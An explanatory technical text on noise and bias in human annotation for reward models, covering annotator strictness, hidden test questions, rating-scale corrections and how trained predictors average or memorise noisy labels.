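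The instructions affected the length of the responses as well as their tone. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Without the researchers' own checks, we couldn't tell whether the crowd was reacting to the tone or to a real difference in accuracy. Those checks are imperfect, because the researchers knew what they were testing, and with about 60 responses per version, the differences between their own three rates could be partly chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance.

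The crowd's error was systematic, so a majority vote could make it worse. Hosking and colleagues used the annotators' most common verdict on each response. If only one annotator looked up a claim and correctly found it false, the others could outvote that annotator. With the confused German students, majority voting improved the results.

Annotators who all miss the same errors still agree with each other, so high agreement did not reveal the problem. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with a similar set-up, annotators' agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. The measure they used, like kappa, corrects for chance.

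It is less clear whether the annotators were unable to judge the facts or didn't try hard enough. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, so in principle they didn't need to know the answers already. But looking up every claim in a product description is tedious, and a confident tone may make people think they don't need to.

More assertive responses also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't prove bias, because good responses may sound more assertive for legitimate reasons. But a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour confidence, and it couldn't learn from the scores which confident responses were false.

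### How much of the conversation annotators see

Sometimes annotators make poor judgements because the task doesn't include the information they need. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and asked crowd workers whether each reply was relevant to the request and how useful it was. Some annotators judged the same replies after seeing none of the earlier conversation, some after seeing part of it and some after seeing all of it. Three annotators answered each question about each reply in each condition.

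Annotators who saw no earlier conversation rated more of the replies as relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that they gave the recommendations the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against them. If a user asked for a comedy five messages ago, an annotator who sees only the latest exchange can't know that a horror film is a bad suggestion. These annotators may have understood the question and read everything on the screen, but their errors were still systematic because they all lacked the same information.

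More context didn't always bring more agreement:

| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

When rating usefulness, annotators also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with earlier messages. For example, a user might say they had already seen a film, then say they would watch it when the recommender suggested it again. Annotators who had seen the whole conversation disagreed about how to score such cases.

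The labels changed a lot between conditions. Annotators' relevance labels with no context matched their labels with full context for 61% of the replies, while random labels would match for half. For usefulness, which had a three-point scale, only 15% matched. Random labels would match about a third of the time, so the extra context must have moved many of the scores, probably in a consistent direction.

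Annotators agreed more when they saw a short reminder of what the user wanted than when they saw the full conversation. When Siro and colleagues showed them only the latest exchange and the message in which the user had first said what they wanted, kappa rose to 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. With a description of the user's wishes written by GPT-4, kappa was much lower, at 0.51 and 0.53. These results show that a project can create or remove label noise without changing its annotators, but they don't show which labels were correct, because the researchers had no ratings from the original users.

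### What hidden test questions can detect

Companies often check annotators by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose these questions and how to pay annotators based on the results. The paper addresses the concern that a company cannot see how much effort an annotator makes, and proposes a bonus for those who pass the hidden test.

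One of their models of an annotator is simple enough to work through. Suppose an annotator works properly on a share θ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If p is the probability that someone working properly gives the expected answer, then:

P(expected answer) = θp + (1 − θ) / 2

When a question has a clear answer, with p at 0.95, a fully committed annotator gives the expected answer 95% of the time. An annotator who works on only half of the questions and guesses on the rest does so 72.5% of the time. Over 20 such questions, they would average 19 and 14.5 expected answers. When a question divides careful people, with p at 0.60, the averages are 12 and 11, and luck would easily hide the difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden questions should have near-certain answers. Hidden questions should also look like ordinary ones, so that annotators treat them the same way.

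Annotators who know about the bonus can also adapt their effort to the length of the test. A longer test makes passing safer, so they can relax until they are only just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially as n grows. With annotators adapting, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little under 60%. The researchers recommend between a few dozen and a hundred questions, partly because annotators can more easily game a small set.

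They find suitable questions by selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six human preference datasets they examined, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. Experts can then check the selection, which is important because a reward model that has learned a popular misconception may be confident about the wrong answer. A hidden question about boiling eggs, for example, could then penalise annotators who know the physics.

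Liu and colleagues tried two types of hidden question on 90 crowd annotators. Some were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared the annotators who got every hidden question right with those who got at least one wrong. The gap in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger for the ordinary-looking pairs, so these were better for identifying accurate annotators.

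They were not necessarily better at measuring effort. In the example above, an annotator who works on half of the questions scores 72.5%. Someone who reads every question with care, but knows only enough to get 72.5% of them right, has exactly the same score. A bonus might persuade the first person to work harder, but it can't give the other the missing knowledge. Telling these causes apart takes different kinds of hidden question:

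| What is wrong | Explicit instruction to pick an option | Easy question in the usual format | Hard question with an answer that experts have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator isn't paying attention | Often fails | Often fails | Often fails |
| The annotator has misunderstood the task | Passes | Fails only if the answer depends on the misunderstood rule | Fails only if the answer depends on the misunderstood rule |
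| The annotator can't judge the answer | Passes | Passes | Often fails |

A test sentence that mentioned only the food would have caught the two German students at once, because they would have labelled the price as neutral. They would have passed a test that just told them to pick the first option.

An easy test reveals little about an annotator's judgement. In their earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked attention by sometimes replacing a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. Yet in the later experiment, annotators recruited in much the same way missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. To catch that problem, a hidden question would have to contain a confidently written claim that someone had already checked and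 found to be false.

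## Strict and lenient annotators

None of these hidden questions would identify an annotator who reads every response, follows the guidelines and knows the physics, but gives fewer 4s than everyone else. A 3 from this person may mean the same as a 4 from somebody else. Differing thresholds caused 37% of the disagreements among Yeh and colleagues' new annotators, and they distort ratings most when people score responses on a scale.

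### From perceived quality to a score

Suppose every response has a quality q, a number between 0 and 4 that the guidelines would assign if they allowed fractions. Annotator j perceives this quality with some random error e, then compares it with four personal thresholds:

score = how many of the thresholds t_j1 < t_j2 < t_j3 < t_j4 the perceived quality q + e reaches

The thresholds can differ between annotators in several ways, as in these invented examples:

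| Annotator | Lowest quality for a 1 | For a 2 | For a 3 | For a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Lenient | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Strict | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Likes extreme scores | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Avoids extreme scores | −0.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Strict only about full scores | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The lenient and strict annotators differ in severity, which is a shift of all four thresholds by the same amount. Range use is how far apart the thresholds are. Someone whose thresholds are close together gives many 0s and 4s, while someone whose thresholds are far apart gives mostly middle scores. The last annotator differs from the middling one only in what earns a 4, which is the fault on the SteerLM list.

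*GPM* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2020) reviews several earlier models of this kind. In some, each annotator has their own thresholds, while in others the thresholds depend on the item or are fixed in advance. Another model drops the thresholds and gives each annotator a bias (how far they over- or underestimate quality) and an inconsistency (how much their scores scatter).

Severity has features of both systematic and random error. A strict annotator is strict again on the next response, so more ratings from the same person won't remove the error. But if many different people rate each response, some will be strict and others lenient, and their errors will largely average out.

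### How much annotators differ

Annotators' scoring habits can differ widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, the annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

*SHOE* (2026) describes a similar pattern among annotators who scored the similarity of human–object interactions from 0 to 4. One gave more 0s than the others, another gave 4 most often, and two gave mostly middle scores. They agreed well on items whose most common score was 0 or 4 and less well on those in between. The paper attributes the lower agreement to those items being more subjective. Another possible explanation, based on the threshold model, is that a middle score has a threshold on each side, while an end score has only one.

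Raw averages can mislead if some annotators happened to get better items. *VetScore* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it estimated thresholds for each annotator while allowing for differences between the items. Its annotators judged how much harm false claims in answers about animal health could do. They were about equally sensitive to differences in harm, but their thresholds differed substantially.

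An annotator's background is a poor guide to how strict they will be. Alfter and colleagues cite one study of language assessment in which experienced raters were stricter and another in which they were more lenient. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested whether six characteristics of annotators, including age, education and English fluency, were linked to their scoring habits. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in baseline scores. Developers therefore have to estimate strictness from the ratings themselves.

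### Why one rating per response isn't enough

Suppose the developers collect two more answers, C and D, to the question about boiling eggs. Both are correct, but D is a little better, with a quality of 3.7 against 3.4 for C. For simplicity, assume the annotators make no random errors. The lenient annotator, whose threshold for a 4 is 3.2, rates C and gives it a 4. The strict annotator, whose threshold for a 4 is 3.8, rates D and gives it a 3, so the dataset ranks C above D even though D is better.

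Neither annotator was careless, and neither would have rated C above D. The lenient one would have given both responses a 4, and the strict one would have given both a 3. If C had gone to the strict annotator and D to the lenient one, the recorded order would have been right. Random assignment makes the two orders equally likely.

If annotators differ only in severity, each score depends on the quality of the response minus the severity of the annotator. When nobody else has rated a strict annotator's responses, adding 0.6 to both the annotator's severity and the quality of those responses leaves every predicted score unchanged. The scores therefore can't distinguish a strict annotator who rated good responses from a middling annotator who rated mediocre ones.

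Developers can solve this by having annotators rate some of the same responses, because a consistent gap between two annotators' scores on those responses can't come from quality. Not every pair of annotators needs to share responses. If Ana shares some with Ben, and Ben shares some with Chloe, developers can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben. But if two groups of annotators have no responses in common, developers can't tell how much stricter one group is than the other.

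When annotators rate no responses in common, developers must assume that they received equally good responses on average. Random assignment makes this roughly true only if each annotator rates many responses. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and two annotators each rate 25 different responses, the difference in average quality between the two sets has a standard deviation of 0.28 by chance. With four responses each, it is 0.71, which is more than the gap of 0.6 between the strict and lenient annotators.

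Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, studied the case where we know only that each rater would give a better item a higher score. Two raters are randomly assigned one item each, and we have to pick the better item from their scores. Wang and Shah proved that no deterministic rule, including picking the item with the higher score, is guaranteed to beat a coin flip. They also found a randomized rule that is guaranteed to do so. It picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores.

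Suppose our annotators used a scale from 0 to 100. The lenient one would give C 88 and D 94, and the strict one would give them 68 and 76. If the lenient annotator rates C and the strict one rates D, C looks better by 12 points (88 against 76). If they swap, D looks better by 26 points (94 against 68). A larger gap is slightly more trustworthy, so with one of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, the rule picks D about 51% of the time. On the five-point scale, the gap is one point either way, so this advantage disappears. The proof assumes that any improvement in quality, however small, raises the score, which isn't true on a five-point scale.

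### Standardising each annotator's scores

The simplest correction is to express each score relative to the annotator's other scores:

standardised score = (score − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation

This removes differences in severity and some differences in how much of the scale raters use. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested it on five-point ratings of machine translations. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.23 to 0.28. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it can handle many raters at once. Differences in how people used the scale therefore explained some of the disagreement, though agreement remained poor.

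Standardising assumes that everyone received an equally good and varied set of responses. An annotator who was given only poor responses may have been right to give many 1s, and standardising would turn those 1s into average scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who tried normalising reviewers' scores as a programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012 and "generally found it significantly harmful". They give this as an example of what can happen when each reviewer rates few papers.

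The correction also handles the full-score problem badly. The annotator who is strict only about 4s has a lower average than the middling annotator, so standardising tends to raise all of their scores, including the 1s and 2s that needed no correction. It also can't recover a distinction that an annotator never recorded. The lenient annotator gives C and D the same score, so they stay tied after any rescaling.

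Raj was more careful with small samples. He used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored model responses from 0 to 100, and trained one reward model on everyone's preferences. He then fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 people to convert the reward model's output into that person's scores. The method pulls each person's slope and offset towards the group average, and does so more strongly when that person has given fewer ratings.

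Raj predicted held-out ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points using one conversion for everyone and 23.3 using personal ones, a reduction of 8.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the offsets, which correspond to severity. Most of the error remained, so much of the variation in people's scores must have other causes. Personal conversions needed at least five ratings per person to be worth using, and with only three they did worse than the single conversion.

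These personal conversions predict the score a particular person will give a response, rather than the score it deserves. They almost never change which of two responses the reward model favours for a given person, because adding an offset or multiplying by a positive slope preserves the order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without them. For a dataset of ordinal preferences, whose labels are a few ordered categories, Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. He concludes that such data need a different statistical model, so the PRISM result may not hold for five-point ratings.

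### Fitting severity and quality together

When annotators overlap, developers can estimate everyone's severity and every response's quality at the same time. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from research on educational testing. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies it to ratings of summaries, the equation is:

log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

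Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of getting a high score on the attribute and τ_c the threshold between two neighbouring scores. Suppose the terms other than severity add up to 0.5 for the step from 3 to 4. A rater choosing between those two scores then has a 62% probability of giving the 4 if their severity is 0, and 38% if it is 1. Fitting the model finds the values that make the recorded scores most probable, so a 3 from a strict rater can count for as much as a 4 from a lenient one.

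The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social media comments, shows how a large project can arrange overlap between annotators. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that 11,143 annotators labelled 50,070 comments. A reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 annotations, formed the basis of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies a Rasch correction to ratings of AI responses from OpenAI's summarisation project.

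In this equation all annotators share the thresholds τ, so it can represent an annotator who is stricter overall but not one who is strict only about full scores. *VetScore* instead fits separate thresholds for each annotator and uses them to adjust the scores before combining the adjusted scores. This requires estimating more parameters from the same ratings. If full scores are rare, there will be little evidence about where anyone's last threshold lies.

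Correcting for raters' severity doesn't always change how items rank. *ReactionBench* (2026) had eight raters score the intensity of people's reactions at 3,257 moments in videos, with at least three scores per moment. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.36. Yet subtracting each rater's estimated tendency to score high or low didn't change the order of the moments in any of the 250 videos checked. This is expected if the same raters scored every moment in a video, because each rater's severity would have shifted all the moments equally.

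Joint fitting can only measure an annotator's severity relative to other annotators. If the whole crowd is too generous, that generosity becomes the model's baseline. The model can also misclassify knowledge as severity. Suppose most annotators accept fluent but false physics explanations, and one who knows the subject gives them 0s. Her scores will be lower than other annotators' on the same responses, so the model will estimate that she is severe and adjust her scores upwards.

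Replacing people with AI raters doesn't remove differences in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models label comments from the hate speech corpus and found that the models differed from people in severity. In a larger group of 33, models with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to be less likely to call a given comment hateful. The models also used some of the response scales erratically. On the question about violence, the fitted thresholds were out of order, although the models agreed well with one another (alpha of 0.76).

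### Comparing two responses side by side

If the same annotator sees both C and D, the annotator's severity cancels out. Their impression of each response is its quality minus the same severity s, so the difference between the two impressions is the difference in quality. Range use also matters less, because the annotator compares the impressions directly instead of first sorting each one into a category. The strict and lenient annotators both prefer D, even though neither would have given it a higher score than C.

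Random error does not cancel in a comparison, because each response is rated with its own error. C and D are only 0.3 apart, so if each error has a standard deviation of 0.5, an annotator will correctly prefer D only about 66% of the time.

This may be why comparisons don't always produce more agreement than ratings. They did in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. In the 2018 translation study, agreement was about the same for comparisons (0.24) as for raw ratings (0.23), and lower than for standardised ratings (0.28), though raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40). *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports higher agreement for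 five-point ratings (0.51) than for comparisons (0.39) after filtering, but the researchers removed inconsistent raters in one case and contentious translations in the other, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Comparisons also don't record how good each response is on an absolute scale, which SteerLM needs to train its predictor. Annotators' personal thresholds can still affect comparisons when ties are allowed, because each annotator has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. In the aesthetics study, some annotators never declared a tie, while one did so in 26% of comparisons.

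### Rescaling scores from written explanations

Another option is to ask annotators why they chose a score and use their reasons to place it on a common scale. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tried this with answers, mostly written by language models, to questions about news articles. Each answer went to five of eight crowd annotators, who said whether it was complete or was missing minor, major or all of the relevant information, listed the missing sentences and explained their decision. The study collected about 12,600 judgements.

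The researchers then gave GPT-4 the article, the label, the explanation and a scoring rubric, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. The rubric listed how many points to deduct, such as 5 to 30 for missing minor details. Because GPT-4 applies the rubric only after annotation, developers can change it without collecting new labels.

To test the scores, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgements. The table shows how far each method was from the experts' average, in points:

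| Method | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" | All 145 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score for each label (100, 70, 30 or 0) | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Average of GPT-4's rubric scores for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-4 with the rubric came closest to the experts overall, but the last row suggests that the individual explanations contributed little. Giving every "missing minor" label the same average score was almost as accurate, so most of the improvement came from choosing better numbers for the labels. For "missing major", the original fixed score of 30 was closer to the experts than GPT-4 was, although the experts differed from one another by 13 to 22 points on these cases.

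Rescaling didn't raise agreement between annotators either. The average correlation between pairs was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as a success, because they wanted finer scores that kept real differences of opinion. But if annotators had mostly noticed the same faults and differed only in how harshly they scored them, a common rubric should have raised agreement.

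A simpler reason agreement hardly moved is that the method leaves "complete" and "missing all" labels unchanged, and these made up 85% of the labels. Their explanations rarely contained enough detail to use. If a lenient annotator calls a slightly incomplete answer complete, the answer therefore keeps its full score, so the method is poorly suited to the fault on the SteerLM list. An annotator also can't explain an error they didn't notice, so the method wouldn't help with the false account of why eggs cook slowly.

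### Reward models for degrees of preference

Some projects ask annotators which response they prefer and how much better it is. This recovers some of the information that a plain comparison discards, but annotators again need thresholds, such as the point where "slightly better" becomes "better".

Developers have often turned these labels into training data using numbers they picked by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference, so that a stronger preference called for a larger gap in reward. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead have the reward model learn thresholds that divide the possible differences between two responses' rewards into seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the recorded levels as probable as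 possible.

Researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and tested the resulting reward models on two public benchmarks. Their main version, in which the thresholds for "better" and "worse" mirror each other, had a modest advantage over the other methods. It had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons, and methods with hand-picked numbers won four of the other five. The learned thresholds were much better at predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the new method was within one level of the annotators' label 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best ordinary reward model with thresholds added after training.

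Afsharrad and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the training labels. When they moved some or even all of the labels by one level, the average score on one benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original data. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can move to absorb a consistent shift. Random labels did more harm, though performance held up when a quarter of the labels were random.

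The one-level shifts are meant to model calibration errors, but the reward model has a single set of thresholds for all annotators. The thresholds can move to compensate if everyone says "better" when the guidelines call for "slightly better", but if only half the annotators do so, no single set of thresholds is right for both halves. Giving each annotator separate thresholds would address this, but the dataset would have to record who wrote each label, and each annotator would need enough labels for a reliable estimate.

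## Why a model can be more consistent than its training labels

Most corrections for strictness depend on knowing who gave each rating. SteerLM's attribute prediction model doesn't have that information, because its only input is a prompt and a response. If a lenient annotator gives an explanation of the egg question a 4 and a strict annotator gives a nearly identical explanation a 3, nothing in the text accounts for the difference. Unless the model memorises the two responses, it has to give both about the same score. That score depends on how developers train the model and turn its output into a label.

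### What the training aims at

Developers usually train a reward model that outputs numbers, such as the one for HelpSteer2, to make the squared error as small as possible. Call the text x, the score that an annotator records y, and the average score that annotators would give this text m(x). If the model predicts z, its expected loss on the text is:

E[(z − y)² | x] = (z − m(x))² + Var(y | x)

The variance measures how much annotators disagree about the text, and no prediction can reduce it. The other term is zero when z equals m(x), so the best prediction is the average label given the text.

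Noisy training labels can be as good as clean ones if they have the same average and there are enough of them. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) tested this on photographs in *Noise2Noise*. They trained one network to clean up grainy images using clean images as targets, and another using grainy images as targets. The two did almost equally well (31.63 and 31.61 on a standard scale of image quality), although the second network had never seen a clean image.

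SteerLM's predictor is a language model that writes its scores as text, and Dong and colleagues trained it with a different loss, cross-entropy. This loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the score that the annotator recorded. If a share p_k of annotators would give the text score k, and the model gives that score probability q_k, the expected loss is:

−Σ p_k log q_k = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

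The first term on the right again depends only on the annotators. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q_k equals p_k for every score. Training therefore pushes the model toward the whole distribution of labels given the text, including the annotators' disagreement.

Dong and colleagues reduce noise by keeping only the most probable score from the model's predicted distribution. If developers instead drew a score at random from that distribution, the labels would be about as noisy as the originals, even if the model reproduced the raters' disagreement perfectly.

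### The average score or the most probable one

Take ten near-identical explanations of the egg question, all correct and each rated once. Their quality is about 3.4, so they clear the lenient annotators' threshold for a 4 but not the strict annotators'. Six go to lenient annotators and four to strict ones:

| Recorded scores | Model that predicts the average | Model that outputs the most probable score |
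|---|---|---|
| Six 4s and four 3s | 3.6 for all ten | 4 for all ten |
| Four 4s and six 3s | 3.4 for all ten | 3 for all ten |

Both models are more consistent than the annotators because they give equally good responses the same score. But the second model's scores reflect only the majority's standard. When two of the ten responses go to strict annotators instead of lenient ones, the average score changes by 0.2, while the most probable score changes by a full point.

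The most probable score can depend on which annotators happened to rate the responses. Suppose 60% of a crowd is lenient and would give a certain kind of response a 4, while the rest would give it a 3. The dataset has ten such responses on each of many topics. Strict annotators would outnumber lenient ones on about one topic in six. A model that learned each topic separately would predict a 3 on those topics and mostly 4s elsewhere. The average score would stay within 0.1 of the crowd's average of 3.6 on two-thirds of the topics.

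Averaging can also recover distinctions that most individual annotators didn't record. Response D was slightly better than response C, but only the middling annotators scored it higher, because their threshold lies between the two. With equal numbers of lenient, middling and strict annotators, C averages 3.33 and D averages 3.67.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the two ways of getting a score from language models that judge responses. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows how often two of the judges picked the better response on RewardBench when they scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without first explaining their reasoning. A tie counts as half right.

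| Judge | Most probable score | Average, rounded to a whole number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% |

Rounding the average removes most of the improvement, so much of the average's advantage comes from its fractional part. The most probable scores were tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the average was right on about 70% of those pairs. These judges hadn't been trained on a particular crowd's ratings, though, so the spread in their scores reflects their own uncertainty more than differences between annotators. The result suggests that SteerLM loses information by keeping only the top score, but doesn't measure how much.

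The most probable score is better than the average when a minority of annotators make large mistakes. If one annotator in ten reads the scale upside down and gives perfect responses a 0, the average for a perfect response falls to 3.6, while the most common score is still 4. Ordinary slips at the top of the scale also pull the average down. Lehtinen and colleagues found a similar effect in images. When random colours replaced many of the pixels, training with squared error pulled the results towards grey, but a loss that favours the most common value worked well even with 90% of the pixels replaced.

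Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, showed how many random errors this approach can survive. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and deliberately changed some of the training labels to a random wrong digit:

| Wrong training labels | Errors on correctly labelled test images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

Even when 80% of the labels are wrong, the correct digit is still the most common label for each kind of image, with 20% of the labels compared with about 9% for each of the nine wrong digits. The correct digit loses its lead only when 90% of the labels are wrong.

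A model can tolerate fewer errors in ratings than in digit labels because rating errors don't scatter as widely. An annotator who is strict about full scores may turn a 4 into a 3, but hardly ever into a 0. If errors spread evenly over s wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches s / (s + 1). This limit is 90% when errors spread over nine wrong digits, but only 50% when they all fall on one neighbouring score. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) likewise finds that the tipping point for this kind of noise depends on how many wrong labels the errors spread over.

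A model can even outperform everyone who supplied its data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games. When its temperature was set low, so that it favoured its most probable outputs, it sometimes played better than any player in those games.

In a more controlled test, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) trained a model on text from simulated experts who each had only some of their facts right. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random from its predicted distribution, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The simulated experts' errors were independent, which is the assumption most in doubt for real annotators.

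### When similar responses share their annotators

For a model that predicts the average, we can split each recorded score into three parts:

recorded score = score under the guidelines + average error for this text + remainder

The model learns to predict the sum of the first two parts. Only the remainder, the part of the error that can't be predicted from the text, averages out.

The model needs enough similar responses to average out the noise in their scores. In the example with six 4s and four 3s, single scores have a standard deviation of 0.49. The average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the average of a hundred, 0.05. New examples can help more than repeated measurements of the same ones. In image denoising, with a fixed budget of 2,000 noisy exposures, Lehtinen and colleagues got better results from 1,000 images with two exposures each than from 100 images with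 20 each.

The model must also identify which responses are alike. A model without knowledge of physics may not distinguish the true explanation of the egg question from the false one, because both are confident paragraphs about mountains. It would then predict a score near their average for both. Its predictions would be very consistent, but they would lose a real difference in quality along with the noise.

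Differences in strictness average out only if strict and lenient annotators rate the same kinds of text. Suppose a project sends all the cooking questions to lenient annotators and all the physics questions to strict ones. The model isn't given the annotators' names, but the topic predicts their standards just as well. It will learn to score cooking responses higher than equally good physics responses, and collecting more labels in the same way will reinforce this bias.

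Random assignment prevents this within one language, but annotators can only rate responses in languages they read. In a multilingual project such as Open Assistant, the model could therefore learn a separate standard for each language if volunteers' rating habits differ between languages.

### Memorisation and held-out labelling

A large enough model can memorize the ten scores instead of averaging them. No two of the explanations are exactly alike, so after enough training the model can distinguish each one by some irrelevant detail and output the score recorded for it. Its predictions for the training data are then as noisy as the labels.

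Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. In the noisiest set, 40% of the labels were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the two models they tested predicted the recorded label for at least 99% of the wrongly labelled photographs, so using those predictions to clean the training labels would have corrected almost nothing. After only two passes, wrong labels were still easy to distinguish from right ones, because the models had learned the general patterns but not yet the exceptions.

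Dong and colleagues trained their predictor for five passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data, which helps guard against memorisation. But they trained the predictor on the Open Assistant conversations and then used the same conversations in the next stage of training. If the predictor had memorised some of the scores, the errors in those scores could carry over.

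In distillation, a "student" model learns from the predictions of a "teacher" model. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* that when a teacher overfits and then labels its own training data, the student's error can stay above a fixed level however much data there is. This can happen because the student learns only from the teacher's predictions for examples the teacher was trained on, which may be very different from its predictions for new ones.

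The paper's remedy is cross-fitting. Developers split the data into, say, five parts, train a predictor on four of them and use it to label the fifth. They repeat this until every part has labels from a predictor that never saw its original ones. In the egg example, a response with a recorded 4 would get the average of the other nine scores, 3.56, and one with a recorded 3 would get 3.67. These predictions are nearly equal, and neither uses the response's own score. Together with a second correction, cross-fitting improved the student's accuracy by up to 1.5% on an image dataset when the teacher overfitted. However, it requires training five predictors, each on a fifth less data.

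For preference labels, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes a safeguard that takes less compute. After each pass through the data, it moves every label part of the way towards the reward model's predicted probability. If a label records a certain win for response B and the model gives B a 60% chance, the label might fall from 1 to 0.96, so later passes train the model less strongly to match the original label. This limits memorisation but doesn't rule it out, because the model has already trained on the labels it predicts.

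Held-out predictions can be wrong, however. Cleanlab, the program that Pan and colleagues used to estimate noise, uses them to apply the method of *Confident Learning* (2019). *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) checked the method against a human review of 40,000 scanned pages labeled by document type. The review found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages, but the method's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. With its default settings, the method found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

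None of the models had trained on those pages, so memorisation can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that the training pages had the same kinds of errors, and the models learned to repeat them.

### When most annotators make the same mistake

Response B fluently but wrongly blames cold air for chilling the shell. If every annotator misses this kind of confident error 70% of the time and gives the response a 4, but otherwise catches it and gives a 0, then a model that outputs the most probable score gives every such response a 4. The model is more consistent than any annotator but wrong more often, because it rewards the error every time rather than 70% of the time.

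A model that predicts the average rating does a little better. It gives these responses 2.8, just below the 3 that a brief correct explanation deserves. With preference labels, if annotators prefer the false explanation to the correct one 70% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to give the false one a reward 0.85 points higher, and a language model that maximises the reward will favour it every time.

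Pan and colleagues express the problem as a decomposition of the expected loss. If ρ(x) is the probability that the recorded label for text x is wrong, then:

expected loss = average over all texts of [(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the correct label + ρ(x) × average loss against wrong labels]

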